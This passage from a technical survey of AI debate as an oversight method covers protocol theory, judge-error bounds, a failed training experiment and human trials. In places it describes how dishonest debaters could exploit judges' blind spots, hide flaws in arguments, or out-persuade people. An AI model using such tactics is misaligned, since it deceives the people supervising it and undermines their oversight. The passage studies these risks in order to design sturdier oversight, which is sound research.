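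If ρ is limited to 4 and the debate has three rounds, the chance of catching a lie in one run is 1/64. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, the complete tree has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. Running the debate 293 times would catch a lie with 99 percent probability, and each run needs at most one human judgment. If Alice could use arguments with ρ = 50 in every round, the chance per run would fall to 1/125,000, and reaching 99 percent would take about 576,000 runs.

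Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgment, even fewer than the new protocol, but its debaters have to work through all 970,299 questions. An honest Alice in the new protocol answers only 297 sub-claims in a run, 99 in each of three rounds, so the new protocol mainly reduces the debaters' computing.

### Guarantees for each question

Prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds on average over many questions, while the new protocol's holds for each question separately, whatever strategy Alice uses. Honesty is also a dominant strategy in the new protocol, meaning that each debater does best by following the rules honestly no matter what the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning reply may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when the best strategy does not depend on the opponent.

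Bob also needs to know much less. In the 2018 game he has to know which of Alice's sub-claims is false, and in prover-estimator debate he has to know roughly as much as she does. Here he only has to understand how her conclusion depends on her answers. A stronger Alice gains nothing from knowing where her mistakes are, because she cannot influence Bob's random draw. She still has to know the true answers to defend a true claim.

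However, Alice can lose while telling the truth. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, she has to find another argument for it or lose to Bob's objection. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, since people should be suspicious of any argument that relies on many fuzzy human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. That is reasonable for a review of scientific papers, but less convincing for a long chain of reasoning in which every step is necessary, the kind of honest argument Barnes was worried about. Formal mathematics can avoid the problem because a proof checker inspects every step, but few other subjects have anything similar.

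### Why no protocol of this kind can do better

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible as long as human judgment is a black box. If every step of an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, the argument is d levels deep, and the questions at the bottom are all different, then checking the conclusion reliably requires consulting human judgment about ρᵈ times.

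Li and colleagues consider a checker that sees the entire argument, has an honest Bob to help and can talk to Alice without limit, but consults human judgment at most m times. They show that some of the human answers can always be changed so that the conclusion reverses, while the checker has a probability of at most m/ρᵈ of asking about any changed answer. If it asks about none of them, it sees the same evidence in both situations and reaches the same verdict, which must be wrong in one of them.

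With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a checker that is right 99 percent of the time in both situations needs at least 63 judgments. The bound still applies if Bob predicts the human answers, because his consultations count as well. The protocol is "instance optimal", meaning the bound holds for each claim, not just for the hardest claim in some large class.

The bound depends on being able to change some human answers without changing the others. This is legitimate for a black box, which could contain any list of answers, but less obviously so for people, whose answers to related questions tend to be consistent with each other. Li and colleagues conclude that debate can handle a wider class of problems only if theorists relax the black-box assumption, which all earlier theoretical work on debate shares. The proof of IP = PSPACE relies on looking inside the computation, but they find it implausible that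 anyone could do the same with human judgment, because it would essentially mean reading the code that implements it. They leave open whether some milder assumption about people would help, or whether a protocol could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

### A first attempt at training

Neither theorem shows that AI systems would learn the honest strategy. Brown-Cohen and Irving suspected that prover-estimator debate was too restrictive to use for training exactly as written, and recommended keeping only its main features. In *When Debate Fails*, an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first complete attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate.

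The experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. In each debate, the prover argued that a certain answer was correct. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

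Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates on each question. After every iteration, Guan and Hou updated the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts (0 or 1). Every fifth iteration, they updated the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers. Updating the estimator more often than the prover approximates the order of play in the theorem, in which Bob replies to a strategy that Alice has already fixed.

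Neither debater learned much. The estimator's Brier score no longer reached some of its worst values from before training, but it kept fluctuating, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. Training the largest for 120 iterations took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory.

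Guan and Hou compare these results with four assumptions of the theory:

| The theory assumes | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities | Its errors varied widely and did not steadily decrease |
| The prover's arguments are stable | Sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| Each debater replies well to the other | The prover barely changed, and its reward stayed negative or near zero |
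| The judge is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

In one debate, the 3-billion-parameter version failed at basic steps. The prover's first sub-claim did not represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent throughout, although it was given the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, not merely to scale, but their evidence does not establish this. A model that cannot break a claim into relevant parts cannot play the game at all, and even their largest model was far weaker than the systems that debate is meant to supervise. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts, although the theorem requires its payoff to be the opposite of the prover's. The results do support their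 narrower point that a proof of good equilibria does not prove that training will reach one.

The experiment also did not test obfuscation. The debates were short, and Guan and Hou did not construct arguments with hidden flaws or measure how often the debaters found such flaws. They recommend making the judge's verdicts reliable and training the estimator by itself until its probabilities are accurate before testing the protocol on arguments designed to hide a mistake.

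## 2025 and 2026: which guarantees survive when the judge is a black box

IP = PSPACE shows that one prover answering random questions is enough for every problem in PSPACE, but its proof does not carry over to human judges, so a second AI may still be needed to argue the other side. The proof does not carry over because IP = PSPACE, unlike DEBATE = PSPACE, does not relativize. A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whichever oracle it is.

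### Where a single prover fails

The sum-check protocol ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point. Suppose the sum adds up a lawyer's judgments instead of a formula's values. A contract may include a penalty clause (x = 1) or omit it (x = 0), and may include a deadline (y = 1) or omit it (y = 0). J(x, y) is 1 if the lawyer finds the contract fair and 0 if not, and the prover claims that three of the four versions are fair. If the verifier draws 37 and then 52, it needs J(37, 52), but the lawyer can judge only the four contracts, and none of them corresponds to (37, 52).

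There is a natural way to assign a value. Exactly one polynomial with degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with the lawyer on all four contracts:

J(X, Y) = J(0,0)(1 − X)(1 − Y) + J(1,0)X(1 − Y) + J(0,1)(1 − X)Y + J(1,1)XY.

If the lawyer rejects only the contract with neither clause, this polynomial equals 8 at (37, 52), in the field of 97 elements. If the lawyer also rejects the contract with both clauses, it equals 24. The verifier therefore needs all four answers to work out the value, and with 100 optional clauses it would need 2¹⁰⁰. A powerful enough prover could still calculate the value, but the verifier could not check it.

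For some oracles the theorem itself is false, so no other proof could close this gap for every oracle. Fortnow recounts that in 1986 he and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle for which some problems in co-NP have no interactive proof. (In a co-NP problem, such as whether a formula has no solution, every no-answer has a short witness.) They conjectured that the same was true without an oracle, but the protocols of 1989 disproved this.

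Chang, Chor and colleagues (1997) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that the theorem fails for almost every oracle. A random oracle's answer to each question is yes or no, chosen as if by a coin flip and then fixed. Their test problem is whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the 2ⁿ questions of length n. The problem is in PSPACE because a program can ask the questions in turn and remember only whether the number of yes answers so far is odd.

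If n = 100, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, so a verifier with time for a million is extremely unlikely to ask any typical one of them. Reversing the oracle's answer to one such question changes the correct verdict, but the prover can send the same messages as before, and the verifier can detect the change only if it asks that question. A verifier that accepted the claim with probability above 2/3 when it was true will therefore accept it with almost the same probability now that it is false. Chang and colleagues pair up oracles in this way and show that the chance that a verifier is right at every length is zero.

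They also found that a single prover is enough for every oracle if the verifier's margin can be arbitrarily small, so that it accepts true claims with probability just above 1/2 and false ones with probability just below. The verifier plays the halving game of 1981 and tosses a coin to decide which half to dispute, whereas in debate an opponent who knows which half is false makes that choice. For a computation of 2³⁰⁰ steps, the coin-tossing verifier's margin is about 10⁻⁹¹, and nobody could repeat the exchange often enough to detect it.

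### Why debate survives

A question in PSPACE still translates into a game between Alice and Bob when the computation calls an oracle, except that the final formula contains those calls. The players set every variable to true or false before the judge evaluates the formula, so the judge asks the oracle only questions it can answer. In the contract example, the lawyer would see an actual contract.

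A simple debate can settle the odd-or-even problem, although a single prover cannot. Suppose Alice says that the number of yeses is odd when it is even. She must then say whether it is odd or even among the questions that start with 0 and among those that start with 1. One of these statements has to be false, and Bob disputes it. After 100 such rounds they disagree about a single question, which the judge puts to the oracle. But to find the false statement each time, Bob has to know the oracle's answers to about 10³⁰ questions. Debate still reaches PSPACE with an oracle, but only if the debaters are as powerful as those in the 2018 theorem.

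In 2025 AISI's alignment team used this contrast to propose a heuristic that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. This is because the verifiers will be people, and nobody can extend people's judgments to the elements of a finite field.

The team acknowledges that it has not defined precisely what counts as a non-relativizing result. Someone may find an application that breaks the rule, which the team thinks could be good news, since techniques that do not relativize are often more powerful. The rule is meant only for verifiers that resemble people. When a program can do the checking, other methods are available, such as the self-proving models Chen and colleagues mention, which learn to prove to a verifier that their answers are correct.

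A result can relativize and still be of little use, because an oracle that everyone shares represents human intuition, including its limits, but not the limits of machine intuition. To model those, theorists add a second oracle, as they did in studying obfuscated arguments.

Fortnow warns against drawing conclusions about the ordinary world from what happens with random oracles, and his own mistaken conjecture shows the danger. The heuristic is better justified, because "black box" fairly describes an AI system's access to someone's judgment. Still, it only gives a reason to distrust certain proofs and doesn't establish that one prover can never be enough for human judges.

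### Larger classes

The same contrast appears in two classes beyond PSPACE. NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a witness that a computer can check in exponential time, so the witness may be exponentially long. One such problem is to decide whether an exponentially large formula, described by a small circuit, has a solution. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that MIP = NEXP, where MIP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can decide by questioning several provers who may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate with each other during the questioning.

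RE is even larger. For each problem in RE, some program eventually confirms every yes-answer, though it may run forever when the answer is no. The standard example is whether a given program ever stops. In 2020 Ji and colleagues proved that MIP* = RE, where the star means the provers share entangled quantum particles. Measurements on these particles can be correlated in ways that no prearranged plan could reproduce.

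Neither result relativizes, because both proofs encode computations as polynomials. For MIP and NEXP, Chang and colleagues showed that the two classes differ for almost every oracle. AISI's comparison gives the provers that would restore each class:

| Class | Provers needed without an oracle | Provers needed with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One | Two who compete |
| NEXP | Two who may collude but cannot communicate | Two who compete and can cross-examine each other |
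| RE | Two who may collude and share entangled particles | Two who compete and can point to places in an unlimited memory |

Cross-examination commits Alice to an exponentially long solution, but the judge sees only a small part of it. For RE, a debater commits to a table of unlimited size, and the players exchange pointers to its entries. AISI calls this construction silly, since no computer has unlimited memory. When a reader asked whether the protocols would always finish, Irving replied that the provers may need unlimited preparation but a fixed polynomial bounds the verifier's work.

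The competing provers in the last column give a weaker guarantee against false claims than the provers in the middle one. Without an oracle, a false claim almost always fails whatever the provers do, but with competing provers it fails only if the honest prover plays well enough to expose it.

### A single prover for computations that tolerate errors

Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on a second, truthful AI. In July 2026 they asked when one prover would be enough to verify a computation that uses an oracle. Their prover runs in polynomial time, and their verifier should make far fewer oracle queries than the computation does.

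An earlier result shows that this cannot work for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that a verifier may need to ask on the order of t questions to check a computation of t steps. This remains true even if the verifier exchanges more messages with the prover, or if a dishonest prover is assumed to have limited computing power, as in most modern cryptography.

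Suppose a procedure asks a random oracle a million questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. A dishonest prover can run the honest prover's program but reverse one of the oracle's answers at random. The program then produces a convincing argument for the wrong result. A verifier who asks 1,000 of the million questions has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the reversed answer. Cheating takes barely more computation than honesty, so limiting the prover's computing power does not prevent it. Doubly-efficient debate can check the same procedure with one question, because Bob knows which answer Alice reversed and can point the verifier to it.

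Chen and colleagues get around the impossibility by requiring the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The verifier can then rely on spot checks:

1. The prover records every question and answer in the computation and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. After this the prover can reveal any entry but cannot change it.
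2. The prover gives a standard cryptographic argument that the computation, run on the recorded answers, produces the claimed result. This step does not involve the oracle.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that k random checks all miss them is therefore below (1 − ε)ᵏ. When ε is 5 percent, 90 checks bring this below 1 percent, whether the computation involved a thousand questions or a billion. The number of checks needed is of order 1/ε. Chen and colleagues also have a version that withstands provers with unlimited computing power, but it needs more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers.

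They argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right means little. They also suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

That does not work for every task. Suppose a contract must pass 1,000 separate checks. A dishonest prover who hides one failure has to falsify one answer in 1,000, or 0.1 percent. If five people answer each question and the majority counts, the prover has to falsify three answers in 5,000, or 0.06 percent. Asking more people reduces honest mistakes but makes the lie a slightly smaller share of the answers. The task would be robust only if no single check decided the outcome. Stability in debate is much the same restriction, and it also excludes long arguments in which every step is necessary.

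Alternatively, Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Such an oracle has a value even at non-binary inputs such as (37, 52), so the algebra behind sum-check works again. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, asks the oracle the question that the first polynomial gives there, and compares the oracle's answer with the second polynomial's value there. A single wrong answer changes the second polynomial at almost every point, so one question is enough even when the computation is fragile. Fortnow had earlier proved a similar result, that IP = PSPACE holds for oracles suitably extended to polynomials.

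Any database of yes-or-no entries can serve as such an oracle once someone has calculated its polynomial. Chen and colleagues give the web as an example, and see their protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Human judgment presents the same difficulty as the contract example, because the polynomial depends on answers that nobody has collected.

### Proofs that grow, and answers with signatures

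An AI system that works with a user for weeks would need a proof that can be extended as the work continues. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, construct a short proof that the prover can update after each step without keeping the full history. It works for robust computations with limited memory, and the number of questions the verifier asks is still proportional to 1/ε. But the verifier needs a secret key to hide which answers it will check, because a prover that knew could lie about the others. Goldwasser and Kalai also prove that, under fairly general conditions, a verifier without secrets or coin flips must ask many questions, even when the computation is a simple majority vote.

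Another solution is for the oracle to digitally sign each question together with its answer, so that the prover can no longer invent answers. Goldwasser and Kalai show that one prover is then enough for fragile computations too, and that anyone can check the proof without querying the oracle. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız independently reach a similar conclusion in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026). Their examples include a laboratory that signs its test results and a physician who signs medical judgments.

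But signatures save no human work when the oracle is a person. The prover needs a signature on every answer the computation uses, so a person has to answer every question. In debate and spot-checking, an AI system can predict most of the answers, and people need to give only a few. Signatures therefore suit databases and laboratory instruments better than they suit training an AI on human judgment.

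Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. An employer may need to know that an employee is fit to work at heights, without seeing the medical records behind the physician's judgment. Cryptographers can usually arrange this when the check is an ordinary computation. It is impossible in general with an unsigned oracle, because the employer can confirm the physician's answer only by asking the oracle the same question, and the question contains the records. Debate does not help, because if both debaters have the records, a dishonest one can reveal them, and if only one has them, the impossibility proof still applies.

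### How little the judge has to read

Debate does not need robustness or signatures, and it also asks very little of the judge. In their February 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a problem f, written DQC(f). It is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, for the honest debater always to be able to force the right verdict. The transcript can be of any length and the debaters have unlimited computing power. If n is the length of the question, their main theorem is

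PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

The "/poly" means that the judge may also use advice of polynomial length, which must be the same for all questions of a given length. In effect, if debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide a problem, it can do so with a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n.

One half of the proof uses the protocol described earlier, in which Bob points to one wrong step in Alice's record of the judge's procedure. For a circuit with m gates, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, which give the number of the disputed gate, its value and its two inputs. Since m is at most a fixed power of n, log₂ m is at most a fixed multiple of log₂ n. For a question of a million bits and a circuit of n³ gates, the judge reads 63 bits.

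Conversely, a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can look at fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If ℓ = a log₂ n, that is fewer than nᵃ. The debaters can skip every round the judge would never look at, and a polynomial-size table can describe everything the judge might do. With this table as the advice, the result is an ordinary debate of polynomial length.

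The same count shows that ℓ must be at least log₂ n if the answer depends on every bit of the question, because the judge must be able to reach all n of them. Letting the judge toss coins and accept a one-third chance of error lowers this minimum by at most about three bits. Proving that a particular problem needs much more than the minimum would be very hard. Showing that a problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 bits would prove that any circuit solving it has at least 8n gates, while the best lower bound the paper cites for an explicit problem is about 5n.

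The judge reads so few bits that misreading one can change the outcome. A judge who misreads one bit of the gate's number checks the wrong gate. Alice's values may well be consistent there, and if they are, an honest Bob loses. With a 1 percent chance of error per bit, a judge would read all 63 bits correctly only 53 percent of the time. To read them all correctly 99 percent of the time, the judge could misread no more than about one bit in 6,300.

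A computer can easily read a gate number that reliably. Reliability is harder to achieve when the disputed step is a human judgment, because the input is a whole question instead of two bits. If Bob disputes the lawyer's opinion of a 2,000-character clause, someone has to read all 16,000 bits, and a single opinion then settles the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the count, and what happens when the judge is a large language model or another opaque system, whose structure the debaters cannot use.

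## 2019 to 2026: what happens when the judge makes mistakes

Most theorems about debate treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. Real judges run out of patience, misread evidence and share blind spots with other people, and a debater who trains against a judge can learn to exploit these weaknesses. Theorists have worked out how much error various protocols can tolerate, and experimenters have measured how often judges reach the right answer.

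### When the judge runs out of patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled a judge who reasons well but can hear only a few arguments. The world is a list of features, and the question has an answer between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, up to N each. They do not lie about features, because the judge could check one and penalize the liar. The judge updates correctly on each revealed feature but ignores that the debaters choose which ones to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

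Suppose a contract is valid only if ten conditions all hold, and the judge starts out thinking that each has an independent 50 percent chance of holding. In fact, all ten hold. Alice says the contract is valid, Bob says it is not, and each may reveal four facts. Alice reveals four conditions that hold, while Bob reveals facts that have nothing to do with the contract. The judge knows nothing about the other six conditions, so the judge puts the probability that they all hold at (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6 percent, and Bob wins with a false answer.

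Bob doesn't have to name a condition that fails, as he would have under the 2018 rules, and the judge learns nothing if he doesn't. With ten turns each, Alice could reveal every condition and win. Kovařík and Carey prove that optimal debaters give the right answer whenever the question depends on at most N features. With N + 1 features, the outcome can be completely wrong.

On some questions, such as whether an odd number of the ten conditions hold, the judge stays at 50 percent until the last condition is revealed. A judge who expects each condition to fail will instead reverse the verdict whenever one turns out to hold, and feel confident each time. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem, which forces the honest debater to use a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix.

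Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably not tracking the truth if its result changes a lot when the debaters swap places in the speaking order. When the pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up, so the order makes no difference. Even then, the judge may miss evidence that the debaters had no time to present. The failures in the paper occur in worst-case worlds, but Kovařík and Carey think they might become normal with a biased judge.

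### Letting Bob overrule some of the judge's answers

A biased judge gives wrong answers to certain questions no matter how much time is allowed. In 2025 theorists proposed a protocol for the case where people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes.

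If people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions, Bob can overrule exactly the wrong answers, so Alice cannot win by relying on them. But he may also overrule correct answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can therefore win if and only if she has an argument that survives any errors on a fraction ε of the questions.

In the earlier example, the claim is that a majority of 99 papers support some assumption. If ε is 5 percent of the 99 questions about individual papers, Bob can overrule four answers. Alice still wins if people find that 66 papers support the assumption, because Bob can only reduce this to 62, but she loses if they find 53, because he can reduce it to 49. An argument that needs all 99 answers fails as soon as he overrules one. The protocol therefore favours the same kind of argument as the stability conditions, although here the judge makes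 the errors, not the debaters.

The calculation treated ε as the share of questions in this one debate that people get wrong. If ε is instead the share they get wrong among the questions they ordinarily answer, their error rate in the debate could be much higher. Suppose people ordinarily face a billion different questions and are wrong about 1 percent of them, or ten million. Trained debaters will steer towards whatever questions help them win, so a debate that involves a thousand questions could draw all of them from those ten million, and people would be wrong about every one.

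Letting Bob overrule the answers to 1 percent of ordinary questions would cover these errors, but he could then overrule all thousand answers in any debate and defeat every claim, true or false. If ε instead refers to the questions that trained debaters raise, he can overrule only ten of the thousand, and Alice can still win with a sturdy argument. Developers can identify those questions by watching the debaters, but they would have to assume that people answer 99 percent of them correctly. The questions may be very odd, and nobody can measure how accurately people answer them without an independent source of right answers.

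Bob also cannot write down his whole set in advance, because there are too many possible questions. The proposed solution, which borrows from cross-examination, is to save a copy of Bob at the start and ask it, whenever a question reaches a person, whether to overrule the person's answer. The organizers reset the copy after each question so it cannot adapt, and test it on random questions to make sure it does not overrule too many answers. But the copy would have to plan for questions that have not come up yet, which may be too difficult for a debater with limited computing power.

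### What "good human input" means

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues outline one for an AI system that is trained by debate and does AI research inside a company. One of its assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people are actually asked in debates.

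Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors, since random ones should average out during training. A judge who picks the wrong debater in a random 10 percent of debates still rewards the truth nine times as often as a lie. But if a judge always falls for a certain kind of argument, a model will learn to use it whenever it can.

Developers would have to show that the systematic errors in human judges' answers are not too large. They would also have to show that the model that imitates those judges during training does not differ from them too much in any systematic way. Trial debates in mathematics, where the right answers are known, could provide some evidence about the human judges, but the results might not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, developers could check judges for known biases, though people may have others that nobody has noticed. It is also unclear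 how low the error has to be.

A judge who sees only the last question in a debate may also fail to notice that a term changes meaning between sub-claims. Cross-examination prevents this trick, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, does not. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, even though they limited the case to technical research and excluded questions that involve value judgements.

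### Learning from a judge who sometimes errs

Whether the judge's errors average out depends on what the debaters are trying to learn. In their November 2026 study of debaters who learn from verdicts, Lechner and colleagues also allow the judge to make mistakes. Let d be the largest number of wrong answers that the best learner can be forced to give when every verdict is right. They prove that for some classes of judges, k misjudged debates cause every learner to give on the order of dk wrong answers. They also describe a majority-vote method for cooperating debaters that gives at most 16dk wrong answers on average, so dk is the right order of magnitude.

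Ordinary online learning, in which the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, is much more forgiving. If k of those answers are false, a good learner makes at most

k + O(√(kL) + L)

mistakes, where L plays the same role as d. When the learner sees false answers 1 percent of the time, its own error rate therefore approaches 1 percent in the long run. For debate, the error rate may stay several times higher than the judge's.

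One of Lechner and colleagues' examples shows why. The right answer is either always yes or always no, and the debaters have to find out which. In each round they choose one of four possible pairs of arguments. Three lead the judge to the right answer and one to the wrong one, but the debaters cannot tell them apart. If the judge never errs, the verdicts favour the right answer by three to one, and the debaters can keep their average number of mistakes below nine however many rounds they play.

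Now suppose that in a random third of the rounds the judge gives the wrong answer regardless of the arguments. The chance of a right verdict falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the verdicts contain no information. Over 300 rounds, about 100 of them misjudged, the debaters will get about 150 answers wrong. A learner who heard the answers directly, with a third of them false, could go with the majority and almost always be right after about 50 rounds.

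Random errors still average out in this example if they are rare enough. If a tenth of the rounds were misjudged, 67.5 percent of verdicts would be right, and the debaters could learn from them. But a debater who loses does not know whether the answer was wrong, the argument was poor or the judge made a mistake. A learner who sees the answers has to worry only about the judge's mistakes.

### Two bounds for a human check

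Zhang and colleagues ask what a person must know about a check before it counts as evidence. They need a bound on how often the check would pass a false claim if the person carried it out perfectly, and a bound on how often the person carries it out wrongly. Call the first probability q, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

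1 − c(1 − q).

In their protocol, the reviewer multiplies the bounds for all the checks passed so far and accepts the claim once the product is at or below a chosen limit, such as 5 percent. If any check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim. The probability of ever accepting a false claim then stays within the limit, whatever the model replies.

In the conference schedule example, the organizer checks one of the 50 requirements at random. A schedule with one conflict passes with probability 49/50, so q is 0.98. An organizer who never makes a mistake needs 149 passed checks to reach the 5 percent limit. If the organizer does each check correctly only 95 percent of the time, the bound for one check rises to 0.981 and the number of checks to 157.

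That is a small increase, but a single misreading can also make the organizer reject a schedule that has no conflicts. If the organizer errs on 5 percent of checks, the chance of doing all 157 correctly is 0.95¹⁵⁷, or about 0.03 percent, so the theorem gives almost no assurance that the organizer would accept such a schedule. With one error in 1,000 checks, the guaranteed chance of acceptance is about 86 percent.

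Splitting a check into smaller ones can help if they are easier to do and likely enough to catch mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. In their example, multiplying the matrices again would expose any mistake, but the person does the multiplication correctly only 93.8 percent of the time, and so accepts a wrong product at most 6.2 percent of the time. Freivalds' test is quicker. It checks the product on a random input and misses a wrong one at most half the time. Five such tests lower the bound on accepting a wrong product to 3.3 percent, and a correct product still passes at least 91 percent of the time. The reliability figures are illustrative assumptions. For a real review, someone would have to establish them, and they would have to hold even when the model writes its replies to confuse the reviewer.

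### Being convinced and being right

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more effectively than winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This held even when the human experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was roughly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

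The AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This partly supports the short turns that debate organizers impose, though length limits also restrict honest debaters.

The experiments measured how well AI persuades, so they don't show whether anyone ended up better informed. A debate between two copies of the same model gives both sides the same persuasive skill, and the important question is whether that skill helps the side arguing for the true answer more. To find out, experimenters need questions whose answers they already know.

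### Early trials

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several such trials that researchers ran between 2022 and 2024. The trials used question sets with an answer key. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates about the long passages in QuALITY did not make human judges more accurate. In 2023 Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that has a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

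Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judges and found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, both human and AI. Making the debaters more persuasive, without retraining them, also made the judges more accurate. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that in the same study, judges who heard a single consultant with no opponent agreed with it more and became less accurate as it became more persuasive.

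These results are hard to generalize because the debaters' advantage came from reading text that was hidden from the judge. The 2018 test with handwritten digits had the same limitation. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges on a wide range of tasks. When the judges had all the information that the debaters had, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

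### People who trust the model

In many real situations, a judge will already know which answer the model prefers and will expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues studied this in two experiments. They used questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and experts had verified the answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with two options each. They then talked to a model that they knew was usually but not always right, and could revise their answers. When the researchers asked the model directly, it answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read an argument for each option, much like a very short debate.

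People were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75 percent by simply accepting the model's answers. Those who read both arguments reached 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, and this overall difference was not statistically significant. However, they did better on the questions that the model got wrong, where a supervisor is most needed.

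The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent. After the research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

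Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more optimistic result from 2022, in which people working with a chatbot did better than the people or the chatbot alone. The participants may largely have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it gives no protection once the model knows more than they do about everything.

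These experiments used models from 2023 and tested only simple kinds of help, and neither included a full debate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues write in the published version of *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that the lack of benefit is weak evidence about the promise of such methods in general. It does raise the standard for future trials, since a protocol is of little use if people would do as well by believing the model.

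### A trial with 507 people

Carro and colleagues published the newest human trial in October 2026. Their 507 participants were not experts, and the questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft (the correct answer) or only supported exploratory research. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

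Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for a single statement. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, so they knew the right answers, but no experts checked the statements.

| What people saw | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
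| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, with a majority vote among judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from an ordinary debate and from both kinds of voting are statistically significant, but the gain on related questions is not. However, the people who watched an ordinary debate started well below 50 percent, so their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points if the debate had just confused them into guessing. The consultancy group started at 51 percent, so guessing would not have improved its accuracy. A final accuracy of 57.6 percent is also far below the 90 percent that Barnes and colleagues had aimed for in their physics debates, although those judges had more time and training.

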